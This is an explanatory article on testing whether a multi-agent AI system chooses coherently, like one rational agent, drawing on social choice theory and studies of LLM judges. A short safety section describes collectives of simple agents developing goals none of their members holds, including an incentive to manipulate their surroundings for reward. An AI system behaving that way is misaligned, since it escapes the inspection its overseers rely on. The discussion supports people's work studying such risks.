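# Coherence tests of whether a multi-agent AI system acts as a single rational agent

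## What does it mean to test whether a group of AI agents acts as one agent?

A multi-agent AI system consists of several AI agents whose interaction produces joint decisions or actions. The agents are often language models with different roles, such as searching for information, writing, and reviewing the result. From outside, such a system can look like a single decision maker because it gives one answer or signs one contract. Decision theory sets out requirements that the choices of a single rational agent should meet, and an investigator can apply the same requirements to a group's choices. A coherence test checks whether a set of observed choices or stated probabilities meets one of these requirements, regardless of what the chooser wants.

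Multi-agent systems range from three agents to thousands. OpenAI put thousands on a single question about the equations of fluid flow, as Conover (2026) reported in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Engineers tell one agent from several by counting control loops. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a single-agent system as one with a single cycle of perceiving, planning and acting, controlled by one running language model. It remains a single agent when the model uses tools or criticises its own drafts. A multi-agent system has two or more such models, each with its own memory, which exchange messages, share a store of information or work under an orchestrator. These agents can share what they know only in compressed form, and the paper cites a finding that after ten interactions the agents' pictures of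 their environment overlapped by 34 per cent.

By this count, a system with three models is three agents, however well their choices fit together. Coherence tests instead check whether the three models together choose as a single agent would.

### How the group reaches a decision

Suppose a firm hands its purchasing to three agents. One is responsible for cost, one for speed of delivery and one for security, and together they must choose among suppliers A, B and C. A is the cheapest and C the dearest. B delivers fastest and A slowest. C has the best security and B the worst. Each agent ranks the suppliers by its own criterion:

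| Agent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Speed | B | C | A |
| Security | C | A | B |

The firm now needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the three rankings into one choice. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared seven such rules in groups of three language-model agents with different expert personas. Four were forms of voting. Each agent could cast one vote, rank all the answers, approve as many as it liked, or divide up to 25 points among them, and a tie sent the group back for another round of discussion. The other three were forms of consensus: the agents spoke in turn, each indicating whether it agreed with the message before, until more than half of them, more than 66 per cent, or all of them agreed. (In a group of three, two agents are enough for either of the lower thresholds.)

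Voting does not settle the purchasing agents' choice. If each agent votes for one supplier, every supplier receives one vote. If the agents submit full rankings, every supplier has one first place, one second and one third, so they tie again. Someone has to concede in discussion or have the authority to decide.

Many systems have a coordinating agent. In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent plans a strategy and sends specialised sub-agents to search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that most systems in commercial use have several layers of coordination, with a top-level supervisor above sub-supervisors that manage small teams. Given the same three reports, a purchasing coordinator would pick C if its instructions were to put security first and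 A if they were to protect the budget.

The decision rule also affects how well groups perform in practice. When Kaesberg and colleagues changed only the decision rule, groups running on the small model Llama 3 8B averaged 54.8 per cent on a set of murder mysteries under voting and 28.4 per cent under consensus. On a test of specialist knowledge, consensus scored higher, 36.0 per cent to 31.1. Part of the difference may come from how long the groups talked, since voting groups took 3.38 rounds on average and consensus groups 1.42. Approval voting produced no winner in 59 per cent of cases because the agents approved too many answers. With newer models the differences look smaller. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put legal questions to groups of three and found that a model with 30 billion parameters did better under consensus (88.5 per cent against 84.8) and one with 8 billion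 did better under voting (89.4 against 87.2), but these margins were not much wider than the spread between repeated runs.

Unlike the tasks in those experiments, choosing a supplier has no single correct answer, because reasonable buyers weigh cost, speed and security differently. But an investigator can still check whether the system's choices are consistent with one another.

### Preference and utility

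Here, a chooser prefers A to B if it is disposed to take A when offered both. Its preferences are complete if, for every pair of options, it either prefers one or regards the two as equally good. A chooser that cannot compare B with C has a gap in its preferences, which is different from regarding them as equally good. If it regarded them as equally good, a small discount on B would lead it to choose B, whereas a chooser with a gap may stay undecided. Preferences are transitive if a chooser that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

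A utility function assigns a number to each option so that a preferred option gets a higher number and equally good options get the same number. For a finite list of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. The cost agent's ranking fits the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, and it fits 100, 7 and 0 equally well, because only the order matters. No utility function fits a chooser that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because the number for A would have to be higher than itself. This chooser has no most preferred supplier, since for each of the three it prefers another.

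In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out that anything maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. To count something as a non-trivial agent, they therefore also require that it act differently in at least two sets of circumstances.

### Rational unity

The philosophers Carol Rovane and Philip Pettit use "rational unity" to mean that attitudes and choices fit together as those of one rational point of view should. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit treats rational unity as a condition of having beliefs and intentions at all. A system must tend to give up a belief when it comes across evidence against it. It must also tend to take a step if it believes the step will bring about a result it wants and sees nothing to be said against taking it. Pettit demands this only within feasible limits and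 under favourable conditions. But the demand holds across time as well as at a single moment, so a group fails to meet it if it is consistent today but forgets tomorrow what it decided. On his account, persons also avow their attitudes and accept criticism when those attitudes fail to cohere.

Rovane (2017), in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?*, holds that a rational agent ought to resolve conflicts among its beliefs (consistency), accept what its attitudes imply (closure) and rank its options and values transitively. Meeting these requirements helps the agent work out what it would be best to do, all things considered, where "all things" means everything within its own point of view and nothing outside it. For Rovane, an agent is nothing more than a body of thoughts and actions united by a commitment to meeting these requirements. Its boundary need not match that of a human body, so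 one human life can contain several agents, and several lives can together make up a single agent.

Coherence can serve as a mark of a single agent because an agent is committed to removing conflicts among its own attitudes, while conflicts between agents can persist indefinitely. If the cost agent prefers A to C and the security agent prefers C to A, neither has made a mistake, since rationality does not require an agent to adopt another's commitments unless its own commitments call for that. A single agent that held both preferences would need to revise them. Pettit gives the example of opinion polls that may find that the public wants lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. Every citizen may hold consistent views, and nobody can reproach the public for the total. A political party that adopted all three positions would be ridiculed, because a party claims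 to have one view.

So when a group's choices cohere, that is some evidence, though not proof, of a process in the group that removes conflicts. A real agent can fail a coherence test, because a commitment in Rovane's sense survives lapses if the agent treats them as lapses. A group might also pass without being an agent, since Pettit mentions the worry that the right behaviour might come from remote control or advance rigging.

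Rovane is also wary of voting as a way to unify a group. She describes a philosophy department setting the requirements for its doctorate. If the members merely vote, and a student asks why a requirement exists, the department can only reply that the vote went that way. To have reasons of its own, the department must pool everything its members think relevant and work out what follows from all of it. Debate among AI agents looks closer to this process than voting does, but agreement at the end of a debate is weak evidence that the agents pooled their considerations. Nguyen and colleagues found that smaller models, when forced to reach consensus, often adopted the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was flawed.

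### Four tests

The simplest test is for transitivity. The investigator collects the system's choices between pairs of options and looks for cycles, such as a purchasing system choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

A framing test describes the same options in different words, which should not change the system's choice. The system fails if it picks option A when told that 95 of A's last 100 deliveries were on time, but picks option B when told that 5 of those 100 were late.

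In an exploitation test, the investigator tries to construct a series of trades that the system would accept individually but that together guarantee it a loss. For example, suppose a system with the circular preferences described earlier holds a contract with A. It pays a small fee to switch to C, another to switch from C to B, and a third to switch from B back to A. It has then paid three fees to end up with the contract it started with.

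Stability over time means carrying out an earlier plan when its date arrives, if nothing new has come to light. A system fails this test if it decides on Monday to sign with B provided that B passes its audit, then signs with C on Friday even though B has passed and nothing else has changed.

A system can pass all four tests with any goal, even a terrible one, because the tests check only whether its choices are consistent with one another.

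### What exactly is under test

"The system's choices" can mean the members' individual choices, the pooled result of those choices, or the system's final action. To test the members, an investigator can ask the cost agent, the speed agent and the security agent separately to choose between pairs of suppliers, and check each agent's record on its own. To test the pooled result, the investigator can collect the three agents' separate answers, apply the aggregation rule on paper, and check the result, which may be a ranking that no agent holds. To test the final action, the investigator can let the whole system run, with its discussions and its coordinator, and record who gets the contract.

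The members' rankings, the pooled answer and the system's final action can all differ. Even if each member ranks the options consistently, their pooled choices can form a cycle. Discussion changes what the members answer, so a rule applied to their private rankings may select one supplier while the system signs with another. A coordinator can also overrule a majority. The pooled answer and the final action coincide by design only in what Kim and colleagues call independent systems, where the agents never communicate and the system just combines their outputs. A claim that a system is coherent is hard to interpret without knowing which of the three the investigator examined.

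### Goals that no member has

The difference between testing members and testing the whole matters for AI safety. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that several simple agents might inadvertently form a collective agent with capabilities and goals that none of them has. Their clearest example is the actor-critic method, a standard machine learning design. The actor chooses actions to get a high score from the critic, and the critic adjusts its scores to match the reward that actually follows. Neither aims at the reward, yet the pair behaves like one agent that does. For a one-step version, they prove that a model with a single reward-maximising agent reproduces the behaviour of the two-part system. Someone who examined only the parts could miss the whole system's incentive to manipulate its surroundings for reward. Designers build actor-critic systems to obtain reward, so the example does not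 show that unplanned goals arise among language models, but it does show that inspecting the members' goals one by one is not a sound way to rule them out.

Whether a group behaves like one agent also depends on how it makes decisions. In a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, Jørgensen and colleagues treated each country as a single agent with a utility function, then tried to predict how much it would pollute after its citizens' preferences changed. When countries decided by the median vote, treating them as single agents cut the prediction error by 88.6 per cent compared with assuming no change. When a citizen drawn by lot decided for the whole country, the predictions were 9.3 per cent worse than assuming no change. Some of this failure must come from randomness, since a lottery is hard for any model to predict.

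There is no settled theory of when a collection of agents becomes an agent. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, calls the lack of a good mathematical account of agents composed of agents a critical gap in AI safety. He wants an account that can describe conflict between the levels, including cases where the whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. He admits he has no satisfactory answer to what separates a real "superagent" from a crowd, so he falls back on the practical question of whether it makes sense to model the collective as an agent. For the purchasing system, that means looking at the signed contracts. Each of the three agents might have a harmless goal and pass every test alone, while the contracts drift steadily towards dependence on a single supplier, an outcome that none of the agents' rankings includes.

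## Why can consistent members produce inconsistent group choices?

The three purchasing agents tied when each voted for its favourite supplier. Suppose the firm instead asks them to vote on two suppliers at a time. The cost agent's ranking was A, B, C, the speed agent's B, C, A, and the security agent's C, A, B. The votes go as follows:

| Vote | Agents for the winner | Agent against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
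| A against B | Cost, security | Speed | A wins 2–1 |
| B against C | Cost, speed | Security | B wins 2–1 |
| C against A | Speed, security | Cost | C wins 2–1 |

The group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so its preferences form a cycle even though each agent's own ranking is transitive. No option beats every other in a head-to-head vote, so there is no majority winner. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, and social choice theorists call it Condorcet's paradox.

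The cycle is possible because a different pair of agents wins each vote. Every agent wins two votes and loses one, so none of them holds all three of the group's preferences. No agent has made a mistake it could correct, so asking the members to be more consistent would not help.

The same pattern appears in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats performance measures as voters and language models as options. It uses a benchmark that tests 23 models on 57 academic subjects and records accuracy, response time and answer length, among other measures. In formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate, Qwen1.5 the fastest and GPT-3.5 the briefest. The full rankings of these three models match those of the purchasing agents, with GPT-4 as A, Qwen1.5 as B and GPT-3.5 as C. The paper reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. But a subject counts if it contains even one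 cycle, and 23 models make 1,771 possible sets of three, so this figure gives little idea of how often a particular set of three would form a cycle.

### How often cycles occur

Estimates of how often cycles occur usually assume that each voter picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three voters can submit 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. The cycle from A to B to C and back to A arises only if each voter holds a different one of the three rankings in the supplier example, which can happen in six ways. The reverse cycle can also arise in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or 1 in 18 (5.6 per cent).

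The chance of a cycle rises only slightly with the number of voters. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) lists it as 6.9 per cent for five voters and approaching 8.8 per cent as the group grows. Two of the eight possible outcomes of three pairwise votes are cycles, but the chance is well below 25 per cent because each voter's ranking is itself consistent. A voter who puts A above B is more likely than not to put A above C as well, so an option that wins one vote tends to win the other.

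Adding options raises the chance of having no majority winner much more than adding voters does. With eight options, three voters with random rankings have no majority winner 27 per cent of the time. *Winning in the Limit* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1971 proof that, for any fixed number of voters from three upwards, the chance of a majority winner falls to zero as the number of options grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for people ranking a language model's answers. With three or more raters, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, even under a model in which some rankings are likelier than others. A purchasing system choosing among fifty suppliers is therefore much more likely to produce a cycle than one choosing among three, although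 a cycle among the other suppliers does no harm if one supplier beats them all.

Real agents do not rank options at random, which usually makes majority cycles less likely in large groups. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) proved in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* that, with three options and a very large group, cycles are most likely when voters rank at random, unless the population's majority preferences are already cyclic. If those preferences are not cyclic and the population leans even slightly one way on one of the three pairs, the chance of a cycle falls to zero as the group grows.

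Small groups can produce cycles more often than voters who rank the options at random. Tsetlin and colleagues describe a population in which slightly more than half the voters rank the options A, B, C and the rest divide equally between B, C, A and C, A, B. Three agents drawn from this population would cycle nearly 19 per cent of the time (6 × ½ × ¼ × ¼), more than three times as often as three random voters. In a larger group from such a population, the chance of a cycle can come close to one half.

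The purchasing agents' rankings, though, follow from their instructions and from facts about the suppliers, not from random sampling. The agents would therefore produce the same cycle every time the firm asked about the same three suppliers. With three others, they might never produce one. For a system with fixed roles, the figures for random rankings are only a baseline, and whether a cycle occurs depends on how the options compare on cost, speed and security.

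### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the firm just needs a better rule than pairwise majority voting. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every alternative has a price. His theorem concerns rules that take the members' rankings and produce a group preference for every pair of options. With at least two members and at least three options, no rule can meet all five of these conditions, given here as Livson and Prokopenko (2025) define them in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*:

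- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a result for every combination of rankings that the members could submit.
- Unanimity: if every member prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's preference between A and B depends only on how each member ranks A against B. What the members think of C makes no difference.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose preferences always become the group's preferences, whatever the others submit.
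- Transitivity: the group's preferences are always transitive.

Pairwise majority voting meets the first four conditions and fails the fifth.

The proof reuses the supplier example, with sets of agents in place of single agents. Suppose a rule meets all five conditions. It must then treat every pair of options alike, which takes a separate argument to show. A set of agents is decisive if the group adopts the set's preference between two options even when everyone else has the opposite preference. By unanimity, the set of all agents is decisive. Take the smallest decisive set. If it contains only one agent, that agent is a dictator. If it contains more, it can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part has the cost agent's ranking (A, B, C), the second part has the security agent's (C, A, B), and everyone outside the set has the speed agent's (B, C, A). The whole set prefers A to B, so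 the group does too. Only the second part prefers C to B, and it is too small to be decisive, so the group prefers B to C. Only the first part prefers A to C, and it is also too small, so the group prefers C to A. This cycle contradicts the assumption that the rule is transitive.

Textbook proofs usually show that a rule meeting the other conditions must be a dictatorship, which makes the connection with cycles less obvious. Livson and Prokopenko prove directly that a rule meeting the first four conditions produces a cycle for some combination of rankings. An earlier proof by D'Antoni covered only rankings without ties. Livson and Prokopenko also prove the stronger result that some combination of rankings produces a cycle through all the options. If the group cycles among suppliers A, B and C, a fourth supplier might still beat all three, and the firm could choose that one. If the cycle runs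 through all four, no supplier can be ranked first or in any other place. Like Arrow's original theorem, this result shows that such a combination exists, but not how often a real group would submit it.

Giving a coordinator the last word means giving up non-dictatorship. If the coordinator is instructed to put security first, the group's ranking always matches the security agent's, whatever the other two agents report. The security agent is then the dictator in Arrow's sense, even though the coordinator signs the contract.

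Giving the coordinator less power changes which condition fails. Suppose the firm follows the majority unless there is a cycle, in which case it adopts the cost agent's ranking. The rankings above produce a cycle, so the group ranks A above C. Now suppose the speed agent lowers its opinion of B and ranks the suppliers C, B, A. No agent has changed its ranking of A against C, but C now beats both other suppliers, so there is no cycle and the group ranks C above A. This rule has no dictator and is always transitive for three suppliers, but it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. A system that requires consensus and stops without a decision when the agents disagree violates unrestricted domain instead.

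In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) found that most groups of language models decide by majority vote, by consensus or through a judge, and concluded from Arrow's theorem that no decision process is optimal for them. That conclusion is too strong for the tasks in the review, which mostly have a correct answer. When agents work on a mathematics problem, the best rule is the one that most often selects the right answer, and it hardly matters which of Arrow's conditions it violates. The theorem applies more directly when agents choose a supplier, because they have rankings of the options and there is no correct answer.

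### When agents vote on reasons

Groups also make judgments on questions that are logically connected. Suppose the firm's policy is to sign with supplier B if B can meet the deadline and is secure enough, and otherwise not to sign. The agents answer as follows:

| Agent | Can B meet the deadline? | Is B secure enough? | Sign with B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speed | No | Yes | No |
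| Security | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every agent has applied the policy correctly, but the group, voting by majority, accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A different pair of agents accepts each premise, and only the cost agent accepts both.

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts where several judges may have to decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call it the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that tries to reason its way to a decision. It can also develop over months when a group votes on connected questions one at a time.

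List and Pettit proved a theorem about judgments that resembles Arrow's theorem about rankings. They assume that the members are perfectly rational, meaning that each takes a position on every proposition, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted. The rule for combining their judgments must work for any combination of such members, ignore who holds which judgment (anonymity), and treat all propositions in the same way, so that the group's answer to each depends only on the members' answers to that one (systematicity). No rule that meets these conditions can guarantee that the group's judgments will be as rational as the members'. Assuming perfect members makes the result stronger, since flaws in real members' judgments would only make the problem worse.

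Their main remedy is to give up systematicity. The group votes only on the premises and then accepts whatever follows from the results. In the example, it concludes that B can meet the deadline and is secure enough, so it signs. Its judgments are now consistent, and unlike Rovane's philosophy department, it can give a reason for its decision.

But the firm has now signed a contract that two of its three agents believe to be against its policy. Each of those two found a problem in its own field and was outvoted by agents with less expertise in it. List and Pettit describe a more extreme case, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. All three think the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise still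 passes by two votes to one, so premise-based voting commits them to making it.

The members must also agree on which propositions to use as premises. The purchasing agents could just as logically start from a different pair of majority views, that B can meet the deadline and that the firm should not sign, and infer that B is not secure enough. These judgments are also consistent, but they lead to the opposite decision. Whoever chooses the premises may therefore decide whether B gets the contract.

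### Ways to avoid a cycle

Some combinations of rankings never produce a cycle. The best-known are single-peaked, which means the options can be arranged along a line so that each agent has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Agents choosing a spending limit might well rank the possible limits this way. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when rankings are single-peaked and the number of agents is odd, the median agent's favourite beats every other option.

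The purchasing agents' rankings are not single-peaked, meaning that the three suppliers can't be placed on a line so that each agent ranks them lower the further they are from its favourite in either direction. On such a line, no agent would rank the middle supplier last. But the speed agent ranks A last, the security agent ranks B last and the cost agent ranks C last, so no supplier can go in the middle. If the speed agent ranked the suppliers B, A, C instead, the line B–A–C would work, and A would beat both its rivals.

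How often real criteria produce single-peaked rankings depends on what is being compared. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of a set of models with a set of three to six measures. In 1,426 of them, or 41 per cent, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. The three measures that formed a cycle in formal logic gave single-peaked rankings in business ethics but not in abstract algebra. Discussion might bring members' views closer to such a pattern. List and Pettit consider this for judgments, where it is enough for consistency that the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all those who say yes stand on one side of those who say no. They are cautious about whether discussion reliably produces this alignment.

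A fixed agenda forces a decision even when there is a cycle. The agents vote on two suppliers, and the winner faces the third. If they start with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If they start with C against A, C wins and then loses to B. The supplier that joins last always gets the contract, so anyone who controls the order of the votes controls the outcome. *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing* credits Black and the game theorist Robin Farquharson with showing how people can abuse committee procedures in this way. The agenda doesn't change the underlying preferences, so an investigator who asked the agents about each pair separately would still find the cycle.

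Scoring rules rank the options by total points. Under the Borda count, for example, each agent gives no points to its last choice, one to the next, two to the one above that, and so on. Because the totals are numbers, the group ranking can contain ties but never a cycle. In the supplier example, the three suppliers tie as before, with three points each. But an irrelevant option can change the result. Suppose a fourth supplier, D, makes an offer that every agent ranks immediately below A's. The cost agent's ranking becomes A, D, B, C, the speed agent's B, C, A, D, and the security agent's C, A, D, B. A now has six points, C five, B four and D three. Adding D therefore gives A the contract, although no agent has changed how it ranks A, B and C against each other.

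Gordienko and colleagues found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, they added Llama-2 to a list of fifteen models. Llama-2 was less accurate than all of them, but its speed was between those of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5, and this dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

The group can also require more than a simple majority. An agent with a transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle from A to B to C and back to A. Support therefore averages at most two-thirds across the steps, so a rule that requires more than two-thirds for each step cannot produce the cycle. For judgments, List and Pettit report a similar threshold, which rises with the number of propositions. In a group of three, however, more than two-thirds means all three. The purchasing agents do not agree unanimously on any pair of suppliers,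 so the firm would avoid the cycle but buy nothing.

A dictator avoids all of these difficulties, as long as its own ranking is transitive. List and Pettit note that company directors have something close to this authority, subject to revolt by the shareholders. If one agent in the purchasing system were a dictator, the other agents' rankings would no longer affect who gets the contract, and a transitivity test of the group would in effect test only that agent.

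### Agents copied from one model

Many multi-agent systems run the same language model several times. Copies with the same instructions may rank the options alike, which should make cycles rare. In a group of three, two agents with the same ranking decide every majority vote, so the group's preferences are transitive even if the third agent disagrees. Suppose each copy independently gives a common ranking of three options 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other five rankings at random. Three copies would then cycle about 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for three voters who choose rankings at random.

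The closest measurements come from studies that use language models as judges, though these compare different models, not copies of one. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic evaluate 20 AI assistants on how well they support people's control over their own decisions. The rank correlation between OpenAI's o3 and each of the other judges was at least 0.914 for every behaviour tested, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on research tasks, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model ranked seven systems with a correlation of 0.96. They disagreed on 715 of 9,874 pass-or-fail verdicts. Qwen was the more lenient judge, passing the work in 648 of those cases, but this hardly affected the order in which the two ranked the systems.

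Human judges may agree with each other less than AI judges do. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026) had people and AI models rank the work of several language models on email threads in a mental-health setting. It measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Agreement ranged from 0.62 to 0.71 between AI judges and from 0.48 to 0.66 between human judges. If there are no ties, two AI judges ordered 81 to 86 per cent of pairs the same way, and two human judges 74 to 83 per cent. At least three of the AI judges were OpenAI models, so their common origin may explain part of the difference.

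But a single model may not have a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of items, such as two jokes or two people in a moral dilemma. A mixture of several rankings often predicted a model's choices better than one ranking with random errors. The effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 to 4.9 and varied by subject even for the same model. Google's Gemma 4 31B seemed to have one ranking in the moral dilemmas and about three for jokes. The highest estimates are the least certain, because the method was less reliable in the researchers' tests on artificial data with five rankings. If each copy of a model in effect draws one of several rankings when it answers, three copies can disagree as three different voters can, and their votes can cycle.

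Different instructions can also make copies of the same model disagree. The judges in these studies all assessed the same work by the same standard, but a designer who makes one copy responsible for cost, another for speed and a third for security is asking them to use different standards. If the copies follow those instructions faithfully, they will rank suppliers A, B and C in the same orders as the agents in the example, and the group's choices will cycle.

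## How is transitivity measured in a group's choices?

An investigator who can see a purchasing system's choices, but not how its agents rank the suppliers, can look for cycles in two main ways. The investigator can ask the system to choose repeatedly between pairs of options, or give it a budget, vary the prices, and record what it buys. Researchers developed both methods to study people, and both work on any chooser that can answer the questions.

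### Counting cycles

Suppose the system chooses between every pair of five suppliers, which takes ten questions. The five suppliers also form ten sets of three, and the choices within each set either fit a ranking or form a cycle.

The investigator can count the cycles without inspecting each set of three suppliers. If the choices within a set fit a ranking, exactly one supplier beats the other two, whereas in a cycle none does. A supplier that wins s comparisons beats s(s − 1)/2 pairs of rivals, so the sum of this figure over all suppliers is the number of sets without a cycle. If five suppliers win 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 comparisons, the sum is 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 9. Five suppliers form ten sets of three, so there is one cycle, among the three suppliers that won once each.

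The statisticians Kendall and Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by the maximum possible. Five options can produce at most five cycles, so the system, with one cycle, scores 0.8. A system that tossed a coin for every answer would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets of three options on average. Its average score would be 0.5 with five options but only 0.25 with eleven, so scores from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable.

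A system can score highly on transitivity within a run and still give different answers in the next. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) describe a method that draws a new ranking at random for each run and answers every question from it, which always gives a perfect score. A method that repeats the same circular answers in every run is perfectly stable but scores badly. They recommend measuring both transitivity within a run and stability between runs. Among the three language models they tested, the most consistent within a run was not the most stable between runs. The difference matters for a group because a coordinator that picked one purchasing agent at random at the start of each run, and deferred to it throughout, would never produce a cycle within a run, even if its choices changed between runs.

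### Random slips and real inconsistency

A single cycle may arise by chance. If the system rates two suppliers as nearly equal, it may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and some combinations of answers will look circular. The investigator therefore asks each question many times and measures how often the system chooses each option.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A also beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, under the same conditions, A beats C at a rate no lower than the higher of the other two rates. The stronger requirement follows if the chooser has one fixed value for each option and the same kind of random error affects every comparison. The gap in value between A and C is then at least as large as either of the other two gaps, so errors should be no more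 common when the chooser compares A with C than in the other two comparisons.

The table gives five patterns, with rates in per cent. The last column shows whether a mixture of rankings, with one ranking drawn for each answer, could produce the pattern.

| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking with slips | 70 | 70 | 85 | Pass | Pass | Yes |
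| People choosing snacks | 84 | 58 | 61 | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| One ranking, A and C hard to compare | 90 | 90 | 60 | Pass | Fail | No |
| Purchasing agent picked by lot | 67 | 67 | 33 | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| Purchasing agents voting by majority | 100 | 100 | 0 | Fail | Fail | No |

The snack figures come from an experiment that Si (2026) discusses in *Is Complexity the Problem?*. A is KitKat, B is M&M's and C is fruit snacks. The pooled choices may fail the strong test because KitKat and fruit snacks are difficult to compare, but Si shows that they could also fail it if every person had a fixed ranking. If 58 per cent of people ranked the snacks A, B, C, 23 per cent C, A, B, 16 per cent C, B, A and 3 per cent A, C, B, the rates would match the table exactly.

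A failure of strong stochastic transitivity therefore rules out a single ranking with ordinary slips, but it leaves open whether the system mixes several rankings or some pairs are just hard to compare. Adding up the choice rates around a cycle can sometimes settle this. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, so in any mixture of rankings their rates add up to at most 200 per cent. In the third row they add up to 90 + 90 + 40 = 220, so differences between rankings cannot fully explain the choices. The total also shows whether the purchasing agents vote or draw lots to decide who answers. They choose in a circle either way, but the total is 200 per cent with lots and 300 per cent with voting.

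Estimated rates are never exact, so even a chooser with one ranking will sometimes appear intransitive. To allow for this, Chawla and colleagues measure how large the failures are. They label every three options A, B and C in order of how often each wins overall. They then calculate how far the rate at which A beats C falls below the larger of the other two rates (A over B and B over C), and average these shortfalls. They count the average as real inconsistency only if it is larger than simulated choosers produce when they have one ranking and make random slips.

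The order of the options in a question can also create cycles. If a system always picks whichever supplier comes first, and the investigator asks "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", the answers form a cycle that has nothing to do with the suppliers. This is a serious problem with language models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families compare answers in both orders. Reversing the order reversed 55.4 per cent of the verdicts, more than the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

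Asking in both orders and averaging the answers can also mislead. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using six sets of short scenarios, each in two orders. The choices of Google's Gemini fitted a mixture of rankings when averaged over all twelve combinations of set and order, but not in any single combination. Pooling made inconsistent choices look consistent here, the reverse of its effect on the snack buyers. It is safer to test each order and each set of questions separately before combining them.

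### Budgets and prices

The second method gathers more information from each answer, because a chooser that spends a budget passes over every other combination of goods it could have afforded. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes giving a language model a role, a list of prices and an income, asking it to divide the money among the goods, and repeating this with new prices.

If the chooser buys bundle X when bundle Y would have cost no more, it reveals that it likes X at least as much as Y. If Y would have cost less, the chooser must strictly prefer X, because it could have bought Y and spent the change on more of something. These comparisons can be chained, so buying X over Y and Y over Z reveals that the chooser likes X at least as much as Z.

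The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any cycle of revealed preferences that includes a strict preference. If a chain of revealed preferences runs from X to Y, then X must not have been cheaper than Y when the chooser bought Y.

Suppose two agents share a purchasing account and take turns spending 10 on two goods. The first always wants twice as much of good 2 as of good 1, and the second always wants the reverse. Bundles and prices list good 1 first.

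| Prices | Buyer | Bundle | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | First agent | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | Second agent | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |

At the first prices, the account bought (2, 4) although (4, 2) would have cost only 8, which reveals a strict preference for (2, 4). At the second prices, it bought (4, 2) although (2, 4) would have cost only 8, which reveals a strict preference for (4, 2), so the account's purchases fail GARP. Yet each agent is coherent and would satisfy GARP at any prices if it did all the buying.

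The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous utility function that gives higher numbers to bundles with more in them can explain the purchases. The requirement that more is better rules out the trivial function that gives every bundle the same number. The theorem applies to a finite list of purchases, so the investigator doesn't need to know what the chooser would do at every possible price.

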